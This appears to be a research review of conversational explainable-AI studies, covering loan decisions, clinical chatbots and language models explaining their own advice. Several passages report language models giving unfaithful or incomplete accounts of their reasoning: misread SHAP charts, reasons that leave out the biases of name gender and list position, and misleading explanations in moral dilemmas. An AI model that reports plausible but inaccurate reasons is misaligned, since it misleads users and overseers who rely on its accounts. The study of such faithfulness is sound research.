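*Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Lomo, Singh and Ray, 2026) puts more emphasis on the danger that dialogue makes people too compliant. Lomo, Singh and Ray suggest that interactive explanations may persuade people unintentionally by making the system seem more human. In their experiment, 100 people judge hotel reviews with either static or interactive explanations. The researchers test whether people who find the system more human also change their view of whether it is trying to help or persuade them, and whether this affects how much they rely on it. The abstract does not give the direction of the results.

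## Loan decisions with a dashboard, a menu chatbot and a language model

The loan study by He and colleagues measured appropriate reliance, which the income and bike-rental experiments did not. Each of its 306 participants had one of the loan chatbots, a dashboard with the same explanation methods, or no explanations.

He and colleagues published the study in March 2025. Aishwarya's 2023 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, had already described four of the five groups. It includes several averages that the later paper leaves out.

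### Ten applications, each decided twice

Participants read a loan applicant's profile of eleven features, such as income, loan amount and credit history, and judged whether the applicant was creditworthy. They also ranked the three features that had mattered most to their judgment. After seeing the AI's advice, with or without explanations, they made a final decision.

The AI was correct on about 78% of applications it had not seen in training. For the experiment, He and colleagues picked ten applications, including seven that the AI got right. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice got about 60% right, so the advice was better than most people's own judgement but still worth checking.

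The AI's three mistakes were rejecting two creditworthy applicants and approving one who was not. It was highly confident in two of these decisions. Showing participants its confidence level would therefore have warned them about one mistake at most.

The five groups differed in what came with the advice:

- no explanation (61 people);
- a dashboard with a tab for each explanation method (61);
- a menu chatbot, where users picked from fixed questions (62);
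- a criteria-checking chatbot, which used the same menu and also commented on the user's own reasons (61);
- a chatbot built on GPT-4, which accepted typed questions (61).

Everyone in the last four groups had to view at least two kinds of explanation for each application.

### Five methods and the questions they answer

| Method | Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Which features mattered most for this prediction? | A chart of how strongly each feature supported or opposed it |
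| MACE | What is the smallest change to the profile that would reverse the prediction? | A sentence describing the change |
| What-if tool | What would the model predict for a different profile? | A new prediction, after the user edits the profile |
| Decision tree | Which steps led to this prediction? | A path through a series of conditions |
| Partial dependence plot | How does one feature affect creditworthiness in general? | A chart of the average prediction for each value of the feature |

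SHAP is a feature attribution method, and MACE produces counterfactual explanations. The decision tree is a readable substitute for the model. Because the model combines the outputs of many small trees, a single path through the decision tree can only approximate how the model reached a prediction.

A partial dependence plot describes the model's average behaviour across all applicants. To find the point for an income of 2,000, the method changes only the income in every profile in a dataset to 2,000 and averages the model's outputs. It repeats this for 3,000, 4,000 and so on. The average can mislead an individual applicant. If extra income helps only applicants with a credit history, the plot will still show a moderate benefit for everyone.

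The menu chatbot showed the same charts as the dashboard and added a few sentences of text. It also displayed typing dots before each reply, because Aishwarya expected that a short wait would make people think harder about the answer.

The criteria-checking chatbot used the three features, such as income, that each person had ranked before seeing the advice. When the person opened the SHAP chart, the chatbot explained how these features affected the model's prediction, then offered to show how one of them affected creditworthiness in general. He and colleagues hoped that people would notice when their reasons differed from the model's.

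They describe this as an application of "evaluative AI", in which a system offers evidence for and against a person's own decision. But Aishwarya calls the same chatbot "personalized" in her thesis and lists evaluative AI as future work. Evaluative AI, as the thesis describes it, gives no recommendation. This chatbot's users had already seen one, so their results are weak evidence about the full idea.

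The GPT-4 chatbot gave people the most freedom, but they made limited use of that freedom. They sent 1,946 messages, about three per application, and around 40% of these were example questions that the chatbot had suggested. Most of the rest were similar requests for explanations, greetings, and questions asking for the chatbot's opinion, such as whether the applicant was creditworthy.

### People followed right and wrong advice more

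The table gives the averages for each group. As before, RAIR measures switching to right advice and RSR measures holding firm against wrong advice.

| Group | Correct final decisions | Agreement with the advice | RAIR | RSR | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
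| Criteria-checking chatbot | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

All four groups with explanations agreed with the advice significantly more often than the group without explanations, and had a significantly lower RSR. The dashboard alone cut RSR from 57% to 29%, so the drop did not require conversation.

GPT-4's users had a significantly lower RSR than the dashboard's users. The menu chatbot's users averaged six percentage points below the dashboard's users, but this difference was not significant. The published figures are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 21 points lower to 9 points higher, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a menu chatbot causes more over-reliance than a dashboard. GPT-4's users also scored below the users of the other two chatbots, but He and colleagues did not find those differences significant.

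The best result for conversation is the menu chatbot's RAIR of 60%. The menu chatbot group was the only one to score significantly higher than the group without explanations, but it did not score significantly higher than the dashboard group. Even the difference from the group without explanations is borderline. He and colleagues tested four hypotheses, so they set the significance threshold at p = 0.0125. The overall test for RAIR missed that threshold in the paper (p = 0.026) and just met it in the thesis (p = 0.012), where the test did not include the GPT-4 group.

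The groups did not differ significantly in how many final decisions they got right (p = 0.059). Every group did worse than the AI, so the average participant would have scored higher by accepting all ten recommendations, including the three mistakes.

The averages also make it possible to work out how often people accepted wrong advice. A final decision is correct if the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. GPT-4's users followed 8.9 of the ten recommendations on average and made 6.3 correct decisions. Only one split fits both figures: they followed 6.1 of the seven right recommendations and 2.8 of the three wrong ones, which gives 6.1 + 2.8 = 8.9 followed and 6.1 + 0.2 = 6.3 correct. The same calculation for all the groups gives:

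| Group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Menu chatbot | 90% | 87% |
| Criteria-checking chatbot | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 87% | 93% |

Rounding in the published averages could shift these figures by up to two percentage points. The figures also include cases where people agreed with the advice from the start, so the second column covers more than over-reliance.

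People without explanations followed right advice slightly more often than wrong advice. People with a dashboard or a chatbot followed both more often, but were no better at telling them apart. Those using the GPT-4 chatbot followed right advice about as often as those using the dashboard, but followed wrong advice about eight percentage points more often, which is roughly one extra accepted mistake for every four users.

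This calculation is a useful check on the RSR results because RSR is undefined for anyone who was never right on a case that the AI got wrong, and He and colleagues do not say how they counted such people. If they counted them as zero, groups with more of them would seem more over-reliant than they were. The chatbot groups may well have had more of them, since Aishwarya found that people who used the menu or criteria-checking chatbot made first decisions closer to the AI's than people without explanations did, even before they saw its advice on a case. But GPT-4's users did worst on wrong advice by either method, so the treatment of missing values is unlikely to explain their whole result.

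People who used GPT-4 took significantly longer than every other group, and almost twice as long as those who used the dashboard. They did not make more correct decisions or report significantly higher engagement.

### Where the abstract and the tests part

In the abstract, He and colleagues report that the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their tests support neither claim. The table shows Aishwarya's averages for the four groups in the thesis.

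| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Criteria-checking chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations helped me understand the influential features (1–5) | – | 4.09 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| I understand why the system gave these explanations (1–5) | – | 4.13 | 3.95 | 4.03 |
| My understanding improved over the tasks (1–5) | – | 3.93 | 4.06 | 4.03 |
| Objective feature understanding (0–1) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
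| Trust: reliability and competence (1–5) | 2.96 | 3.30 | 3.28 | 3.41 |
| Trust: understandability and predictability (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.67 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Trust: general trust in the system (1–5) | 2.87 | 3.40 | 3.41 | 3.38 |

In the first three rows, which cover perceived understanding, He and colleagues found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two menu-based chatbots. Dashboard users even gave the highest average rating for understanding why the system gave its explanations. Accordingly, He and colleagues treat the hypothesis about understanding as unsupported and write in their discussion that the conversational interface "failed to facilitate a significantly better user understanding, trust, and appropriate reliance".

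Objective feature understanding measures how closely the user's three most important features match SHAP's ranking. The model's top feature is worth 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the points for the user's first, second and third choices, the usual version of the score is:

**Objective feature understanding** = (*r*₁ + 0.63 × *r*₂ + 0.5 × *r*₃) ÷ (11 + 0.63 × 10 + 0.5 × 9)

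Suppose the model relied most on credit history, then on income, and least on the area where the applicant lives. A user who ranks credit history first, area second and income third scores (11 + 0.63 + 5) ÷ 21.8, or 0.76. Someone who picked three features at random would average about 0.59.

On this measure, users of the dashboard and the two menu-based chatbots did about equally well. GPT-4's users did significantly worse than all three groups, although the paper does not give their average. This was despite requesting SHAP more often than the other chatbots' users did. They may have found the ranking harder to pick out of GPT-4's text, but the experiment did not test this.

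The score is a debatable measure of understanding because participants ranked the features behind their own decisions, not the ones they thought the model had used. A loan officer who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly. When the model is wrong, a high score may mean that the user has adopted the reasons behind its mistake. Participants with higher scores tended to make more correct decisions (r = 0.33) but also to have a lower RSR (r = −0.30).

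GPT-4's low score may therefore mean that people adopted the model's conclusions without sharing its reasons. That would still be bad for empowerment, because they would struggle to defend their decisions.

The abstract's claim about trust is no better supported. The interface significantly affected only one of the three questionnaire scales that He et al. used, the one for understandability and predictability. People with the dashboard or either menu-based chatbot scored higher on it than people without explanations. The dashboard and the chatbots did not differ significantly on any of the three scales.

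The menu chatbot's largest advantage over the dashboard was 0.11 points on a five-point scale. He et al. regard this as partial support for the hypothesis that conversation raises trust. Aishwarya, whose thesis has the same reliance results for these four groups, calls the hypothesis unsupported, which is the better reading. Moreover, the scale measures whether people feel they can understand and predict the system, which is closer to perceived understanding than to trust.

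GPT-4 users tended to report slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations, although the difference was not significant. Yet they accepted more of the AI's mistakes than dashboard users did, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed their over-reliance.

### Whether people had an illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that both the dashboard and the chatbots caused over-reliance by creating an illusion of explanatory depth. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced this term in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write a step-by-step explanation of how one worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Ratings fell much less for procedures and the plots of films, so the effect was not simply general overconfidence.

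Rozenblit and Keil proposed that people overestimate their understanding partly because they mistake what they can work out with a device in front of them for what they know. Similarly, a user who can call up a chart of a model's reasons at any time may feel that she knows those reasons until she has to state them herself. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues tested this by showing SHAP explanations to people with no technical training. The participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it.

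He and colleagues did not use this procedure. They asked participants to rate their understanding once, after the tenth decision, and never had them explain the model or predict its output. They therefore inferred the illusion from other results rather than measuring it.

Their main evidence is a set of correlations. People who rated their understanding of the features more highly tended to have a lower RSR (r = −0.29), as did people who found the explanations clear (r = −0.24) or useful (r = −0.30). One would expect this if feeling well informed made people less critical.

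But objective feature understanding had almost the same correlation with RSR. If the over-reliance came from false understanding, real understanding should have protected people from it. Either the objective score does not measure real understanding, and so can't be used to detect an illusion of understanding, or something else caused the over-reliance.

One possible explanation is that a general tendency to trust technology led participants both to rate their understanding highly and to accept wrong advice, without either causing the other. Participants who were more trusting in general rated their understanding more highly (r = 0.34) and had a lower RSR (r = −0.19).

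The GPT-4 group provides somewhat better evidence. Its users matched the model's reasons less well than the other groups with explanations did, but they did not rate the explanations significantly less clear, complete or useful. An illusion would produce this pattern. He and colleagues also note that people's confidence before and after the advice seemed to differ more with GPT-4 than with the menu chatbot. However, average confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

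Aishwarya offers the simpler explanation that people may regard an AI as more rational just because it comes with explanations. They could then accept its mistakes without any illusion about their own understanding. To distinguish between the two accounts, researchers could ask half the users to explain the model's prediction in their own words before making a final decision. If an illusion was causing the over-reliance, these users' self-ratings should fall and their RSR should rise.

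### Crowd workers, three mistakes and a late addition

The participants were crowd workers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They received a flat £4, based on an expected half hour, plus 5p for each correct final decision. Those who used GPT-4 took 62 minutes on average, so they earned less than £4 an hour before the bonus. Missing a 5p bonus gives a tired participant little reason to keep checking for mistakes. A loan officer who has to answer for a bad loan has more reason to check, and probably more knowledge to check with.

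He and colleagues also excluded 107 of the 352 people they recruited for the first four groups, for failing an attention check or having incomplete data. The results come from fairly attentive crowd workers who had to open the explanations. In everyday use, many people might not open them, which could weaken both the benefit and the harm.

All the evidence on over-reliance comes from the same three mistakes. The 306 participants give precise information about those mistakes but very little about others. If the model's reasons happened to sound convincing in these cases, people may have looked more gullible than they would with a more obvious error. The result could also differ for medical images or investments, where people bring other knowledge to the decision.

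The GPT-4 finding needs the most caution. He and colleagues had preregistered their hypotheses for the other four groups, and added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up. Random assignment made the first four groups comparable, but the people who used GPT-4 joined later, so some of the difference could come from who signed up. That probably doesn't explain an RSR of 11% on its own, but the comparison with the dashboard is exploratory and needs repeating with both groups recruited together. The researchers released their data and code in February 2025 as *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper*, so others can at least check how the RSR results depend on people with few or no relevant cases.

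OpenAI has since superseded GPT-4. A newer model might report the results of the explanation methods more accurately, which could help people notice weak reasons, but it might also make weak reasons more persuasive. The paper reports no check of whether GPT-4's wording matched the methods' results, so readers cannot tell whether inaccurate explanations misled its users or accurate explanations of a wrong prediction persuaded them.

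## Health workers using conversational explanations

The participants in the loan study accepted most of the AI's mistakes, but they were crowd workers, who probably knew little about lending. A nurse reading a prediction about diabetes can compare it with what she knows about the disease and the patient, which might help her reject a wrong prediction that would convince a lay user. Her knowledge could also mislead her if familiar medical facts in the explanation make a wrong prediction seem sound.

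### How TalkToModel turns a question into an operation

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, tested the chatbot TalkToModel on health workers before ChatGPT existed. TalkToModel uses a language model, T5, only to translate the user's question into a command made up of fixed operations, not to write the answers.

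Suppose a doctor asks how likely patient 57 would be to have diabetes if the patient's glucose level rose by 100.

1. T5 translates the question into three operations: select patient 57, add 100 to glucose, calculate the likelihood of diabetes.
2. The software runs them on the prediction model.
3. It puts the result into a ready-made sentence.

If the doctor then asks "What if their BMI went up by 3 instead?", another operation retrieves the earlier selection, so the answer is still about patient 57.

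As T5 generates a command, the software gives a probability of zero to any word that would break the rules of the command language. The command therefore follows the rules, but it may not be what the user meant. On 190 test questions about diabetes, the best version of T5 produced exactly the right command 76.8% of the time. Its accuracy was only 51.2% on questions that needed a combination of operations missing from its training examples.

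For "why?" questions, TalkToModel compares five candidate feature attributions, one from SHAP and four from LIME with different settings. It checks their faithfulness by making small random changes to the features that each one ranks highest:

**Fudge score** = average size of the change in the prediction when the chosen features change slightly

If glucose matters more than age to a prediction, changing glucose should move the prediction more. The software scores each candidate explanation by how much the prediction moves when its top feature is changed, then its top two, and so on up to half the features. It adds up these scores and generally uses the explanation with the highest total.

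### More correct answers in half the time

Slack and colleagues recruited 45 health workers, including doctors, pharmacists and medical scribes, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Almost none of the health workers had studied machine learning. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model using TalkToModel and five similar ones using a point-and-click explanation dashboard, in random order. They could also answer "Could not determine".

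| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, TalkToModel | ML professionals, dashboard | ML professionals, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The last row is the product of the first two. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Most people in both groups found TalkToModel easier (82% of health workers and 85% of ML professionals). Among health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard, compared with 54% of ML professionals. But 54% is only seven of 13 people, so the groups may not really differ.

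Part of TalkToModel's advantage came from easier navigation. Health workers made 57 mistakes with the dashboard. Two questions about the most important features for individual predictions accounted for 27 of them (47%), because answering these questions meant finding the right tab, selecting the right patient and ranking the features. The other 30 mistakes were still more than the 16 that health workers made on all the questions with TalkToModel.

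The test also suited the chatbot. One question asked for patient 57's likelihood of diabetes after a rise in glucose and BMI, and a participant could type this into the chat almost word for word and copy the answer. The results therefore measure how well people could get facts from each interface, not what they would remember without it, which the income experiment tested. Medical knowledge seems to have been unnecessary, since the ML professionals did at least as well with TalkToModel as the health workers did.

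None of the questions asked participants to accept or reject a prediction. One question in each set asked how many people the model had misclassified, which the software could count because it already had the true diagnoses. TalkToModel can also describe the kinds of patients a model tends to get wrong. In a sample conversation, it identifies a group of 53 patients, defined partly by BMI and glucose level, for whom the model was wrong 62.3% of the time. A doctor who knew this would have good reason to doubt the model's prediction for a similar patient, but the experiment did not test whether health workers would use the information this way.

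### The same explanations in a chat and on a dashboard

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a newer chatbot, the Explainability Assistant, with the same kind of dashboard. Both gave access to the same model for predicting heart disease and the same explanation methods: SHAP, counterfactual explanations and a what-if tool. This comparison is well suited to isolating the effect of conversation, but the study was very small. Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people and excluded five whose answers suggested they had used AI or taken part only for the money. The remaining five were mostly students in health subjects.

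The Explainability Assistant uses a language model only to choose which functions to run and to tell users what it is about to do. The software then displays the results in fixed templates, without passing them to the language model. This keeps patients' records away from the company that runs the model and prevents the model from misreporting results. The loan study's GPT-4 chatbot had no such safeguard.

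The language model can still choose the wrong function or the wrong patient. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which the participants used, responded correctly in 87% of 343 test cases. It handled only two of the 15 cases in which the request conflicted with the earlier conversation, because it usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking. A clinician could therefore receive an accurate explanation of a prediction for the wrong patient.

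Participants rated the chatbot higher for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, with a median difference of two points on a five-point scale. The median difference was zero for trust and for how likely they were to use each tool in future. The participant with the most clinical experience gave both tools the same ratings on every question. This is consistent with conversation mainly helping beginners, but one person is very little evidence.

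All five participants used both tools correctly to find a patient's prediction and to see the effect of changing one feature. When asked which feature had contributed most to a patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chatbot. With the dashboard, all five instead named the most important feature for patients in general, and two remarked that the question was ambiguous. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side, while the chatbot gave the one for the patient under discussion.

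The questions differed between the two tools, which weakens the comparison. For example, participants had to describe the model when they used the chatbot and the dataset when they used the dashboard. Slack and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning the question sets to the tools.

The chatbot also caused a confusion that the dashboard did not. When asked which model made the predictions, one participant answered "Gemini", but a separate decision tree had made them. Someone who thinks a well-known language model diagnosed the patient can't easily judge how reliable the diagnosis is. All three participants who were interviewed recommended combining the chatbot and the dashboard in one tool.

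One participant, drawing on experience in primary care in Estonia, pointed out that family doctors there don't have one of the model's inputs, the number of major blood vessels visible in a fluoroscopy (a type of X-ray examination). The explanation methods could not have revealed this problem with the model.

### Medical evidence beside the prediction

Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) had already combined charts with a chatbot in *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*. They used TalkToModel's method to answer questions about the prediction model, and Claude Haiku, a general language model, to answer all other questions. They also added scientific evidence about diabetes risk factors. Another language model collected the references, and people then checked them. When a user clicks a help button beside a chart, the relevant evidence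 appears in the chat.

Thirty health professionals, 23 of them nurses, used the system for a series of tasks. Twenty-nine of them found that the chatbot helped them understand the explanations, and 28 found that the evidence increased their trust. But no group used the charts alone, so the study cannot show how much the conversation added. Samimi and colleagues also excluded people who asked far fewer questions than the others, which probably removed some who found the chatbot unhelpful.

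Samimi and colleagues conclude that the evidence "calibrated trust". Calibrated trust is higher when the system is right and lower when it is wrong, but the study measured only how much people trusted it overall. The average trust rating rose from 3.37 in the first task to 3.88 in the last. Some of the rise may come from people getting used to the system, or from a change in wording, since the last task used questions adapted from a different questionnaire.

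The model classified 73.3% of test patients correctly, so it was wrong about more than one in four. The evidence could do little to identify those patients, because a paper's finding that high glucose is a risk factor for diabetes is equally true for a patient the model misclassified.

The same problem affects the chart that participants consulted most. It compared the medically established range for a factor such as glucose with an "AI-observed range", the middle half of the values among all patients with the same prediction. The chart would therefore show the same AI-observed glucose range for a patient wrongly classified as diabetic as for one correctly classified. Seventeen participants said that the overlap between the two ranges increased their confidence. However, Samimi and colleagues had chosen the middle half, after also trying the middle 80%, partly because it matched the medical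 ranges well.

One participant believed the references showed that a decision was "not generated by the AI system in error". This is a misunderstanding, because the model learned only from patient data and did not use the references. It also shows how medical knowledge could increase over-reliance, since a reader who recognises the facts as true may accept the prediction too.

Other participants were more careful. Eight said that AI could not fully replace a clinician, and one said that "just because a paper is referenced does not mean that it is scientifically robust". Their caution is encouraging, but the study did not test whether they would notice a wrong prediction.

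An early version of the system included a chart of the model's typical mistakes. Two nurses who helped with the design understood the chart but doubted that it was clinically relevant, and the final system does not include it. The chart may have been the part most likely to help users decide when to disagree with the model.

### An explanation that makes clinical sense

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing how an algorithm reached its advice does not give health workers what they need. The researchers interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and observed them during their shifts, and also interviewed six AI experts. In their example, a system recommends a change in medication and explains it with scores such as +0.12 for age and +0.15 for kidney function. A nurse needs to know why the change makes sense for this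 patient, and she can't learn that from the scores.

Meske and colleagues propose that generative AI should provide such reasons in conversation and adapt them to the user's training and language. They would sometimes favour an explanation that is plausible in context over a full account of the algorithm. This could make advice much easier to use, but a language model might produce a plausible reason even for a wrong dose. They recognise that designers would have to keep the explanations faithful, and that someone would have to take responsibility for decisions based on imperfect ones. They illustrate their proposals with mock-up screens and do not test them on clinical decisions.

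Their observations also showed that staffing and shift patterns affect what explanations nurses need. Samimi and colleagues' participants used the system for 41 minutes on average, but a nurse on a home visit is unlikely to have that long.

### Whether clinicians would reject a wrong prediction

Slack and colleagues, Barbu and colleagues, and Samimi and colleagues all used models that made mistakes, but none of them asked health workers to overrule a prediction the researchers knew was wrong. They therefore measured preference, speed, trust and how accurately participants answered questions about the model, but not appropriate reliance.

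Küper and colleagues (2025) studied how 223 dermatologists relied on AI when classifying skin lesions, and found both over-reliance and under-reliance. Professional knowledge evidently did not prevent over-reliance. The dermatologists' trust in the system accounted for at most 24% of the variation in their reliance, so trust ratings were a poor guide to reliance, as they were among lay users. Barbu and colleagues cite the study as evidence about trust, not conversation, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot would have made the dermatologists more or less critical.

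Researchers could use the heart-disease model to test directly whether clinicians are more likely to send a sick patient home when they use the chatbot than when they use the dashboard. The model misclassified 12 of the 60 patients its developers had set aside for testing, and the published accuracy figures imply that seven of those 12 had heart disease that it missed. Clinicians could judge such patients before and after seeing the prediction, some with the chatbot and others with the dashboard, and researchers could then compare the two groups' RSR.

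## Chatbots that explain their own answers

The health chatbots and the GPT-4 loan chatbot each explained the predictions of a separate model. In the most common arrangement today, a single language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, both gives the advice and answers when the user asks why.

When a language-model chatbot explains its own advice, it normally has no calculated result, such as SHAP scores, to report. It writes the explanation the same way it wrote the advice, by producing text that fits the conversation so far, which now includes the advice. The explanation may be accurate, but this process does not guarantee it.

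### Who notices a misreported explanation

A chatbot that reports on a separate model can make mistakes too, but a reader can check its wording against the calculated result. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts and laypeople judge such answers differently. They took 20 exchanges from an earlier study in which people had asked a chatbot about loan and diabetes predictions. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople saw the output of the explanation method and two answers based on it, one from the original chatbot's ready-made template and one from an OpenAI language model. The table gives their average ratings for factual correctness on a scale of 1 to 5.

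| Type of explanation | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Feature attribution (SHAP) | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Counterfactual | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Medical or financial background | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

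Experts found the language model significantly less accurate than the templates overall, while laypeople saw no significant difference. The language model did worst with SHAP. The designers had flipped the chart's axis so that positive bars always favoured a good outcome, and the model sometimes read them the other way round despite its instructions. Laypeople still tended to prefer its answers, even for SHAP. Both groups found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates.

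The raters barely agreed about correctness, even within each group, so the averages are a rough guide. The laypeople also came from the researchers' own networks. But the pattern fits the idea that people without technical knowledge judge accuracy partly by how well an answer reads. Unlike users of an ordinary chatbot, the laypeople had the calculated result in front of them.

An accurate report of a separate system doesn't always help the user either. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) considers refusals in which several rules would each block approval on their own. If an applicant's income and her credit history are each enough for a refusal, the answer "your income is too low" is true, but a higher income alone won't get her the loan. She can find this out by asking what would happen if she earned more, provided the chatbot reruns the rules before answering.

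### The travel assistant's reasons

Mathur and Desai's travel scenario shows how explanations change when there is nothing to rerun. David, who is planning a weekend away, tells a chatbot that he likes the outdoors, has a limited budget and is travelling with a child. It recommends a destination. When he asks why, it says it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because he had mentioned the child and outdoor activities.

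Mathur and Desai consider this answer useful because it relates the recommendation to David's circumstances. But it may be a false account of how the model arrived at the recommendation. The model might have suggested the same place to anyone asking for a weekend trip, perhaps because its training data mention that place often, and then picked out remarks that fit the suggestion. The answer also does not mention David's budget, and he cannot tell whether the budget played no part or the model left it out.

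*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) cites a distinction between explanations, which describe how a system arrived at a recommendation, and justifications, which describe why the user might like the item. A justification is enough if David only wants to know whether the place suits a child, and he can check it by looking up the parks. He needs an explanation if he wants to know whether the chatbot took his budget into account.

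A follow-up question doesn't close this gap. David could ask, "Would you have suggested the same place if I were travelling alone?", but the model would answer with more text that fits the conversation. To find out, he would have to start a new chat, leave out the child and see what it recommends. He would need to do this several times because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model can give different answers and different explanations for the same input. Researchers have run this kind of test on a large scale.

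### Comparing stated reasons with what moved the choice

Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, asked language models to recommend one of five fictional family doctors and give a reason in a sentence or two. They randomly varied each doctor's name, place in the list, patient rating, fee, number of reviews and other details. With these details randomized, any tendency to choose doctors more often when they appear first must be caused by their position. The researchers collected 40,068 responses from GPT-4o-mini and six small open-weight models, which anyone can download.

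The table compares how much some of these features influenced the choice with how often the models mentioned them. The first column shows the largest change each feature could make to a doctor's chance of being selected, as a share of the total for all features.

| Feature | Share of influence on the choice | Share of reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient rating | 37.7% | 57–91%, depending on the model |
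| Fee | 24.1% | 42–56%, depending on the model |
| Place in the list | 8.2% | 4% or less |
| Ethnicity suggested by the name | 3.5% | 0.03% or less |
| Gender suggested by the name | 3.0% | 0.03% or less |

The models' reasons were largely right about the main influences on their choices. When a model said it chose a doctor "because of her high rating", the rating had usually affected the choice. But models picked doctors with female names 2.5 percentage points more often than those with male names, and picked the last doctor in the list about six points less often than the first. Their reasons almost never mentioned either influence, and a patient who doesn't know about these influences can't object to them.

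A reason of one or two sentences cannot cover every small influence, so leaving out a 2.5-point effect is a minor fault in a single answer. The models also treated names differently within the same gender and ethnic group, so some of the effect may come from how familiar each name was. Gillani and Baig also tested four newer Claude models, but with only 50 choices each, which is too few to establish whether names mattered.

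*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026), an earlier experiment by the same group, used hotels and included more commercial models. The features that models mentioned correlated with those that influenced their choices, at 0.59 to 0.85 depending on the model. The models acted on a hotel's position in the list and its number of reviews without mentioning them, and mentioned the brand more often than its influence warranted.

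### Predicting a model from its explanation

In these audits, users could still learn something useful about a model from incomplete reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They used the idea behind Mindlin and colleagues' income experiment, that reading a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

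They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of patients, employees and others, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. For example, a model might have to judge whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted its answer for a person who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs and calculated:

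**Normalised gain** = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, it removes 8 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 27%. A gain of 100% would mean explanations made the model perfectly predictable.

All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Average gains were highest for diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question, but Mayne and colleagues estimated for two models that this inconsistency accounted for less than half of those errors.

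Explanations written by a different model produced most of the gain. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. So models seem to have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks, but any competent model supporting the same answer would have written most of what their explanations conveyed.

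Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A user who heard only the first answer would have formed a clear but wrong idea of how the model decides.

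The predictors were language models, so the gains do not show that people would learn as much. Each explanation was also a single statement, with no follow-up questions. The gains are still better evidence about current systems than results from the older method of planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model reports using it. That method works only when the hint changes the model's answer, which happens less often with newer models.

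For advice, the most useful explanation is often a counterfactual, which shows what change would have led to a different answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to classify a text, such as a film review, and then edit it just enough to reverse their own answer. When given the edited text, larger models reversed their answer more often, by about 12 percentage points for every doubling in size. The models came from the older LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, so current ones may do better.

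Kalyvas and colleagues found that asking a model to name its reasons before editing led to edits that were closer to the evidence human annotators had marked, but less likely to reverse the model's answer. The explanations looked more sensible but described the model less accurately, which is a risk for anyone who designs explanations.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

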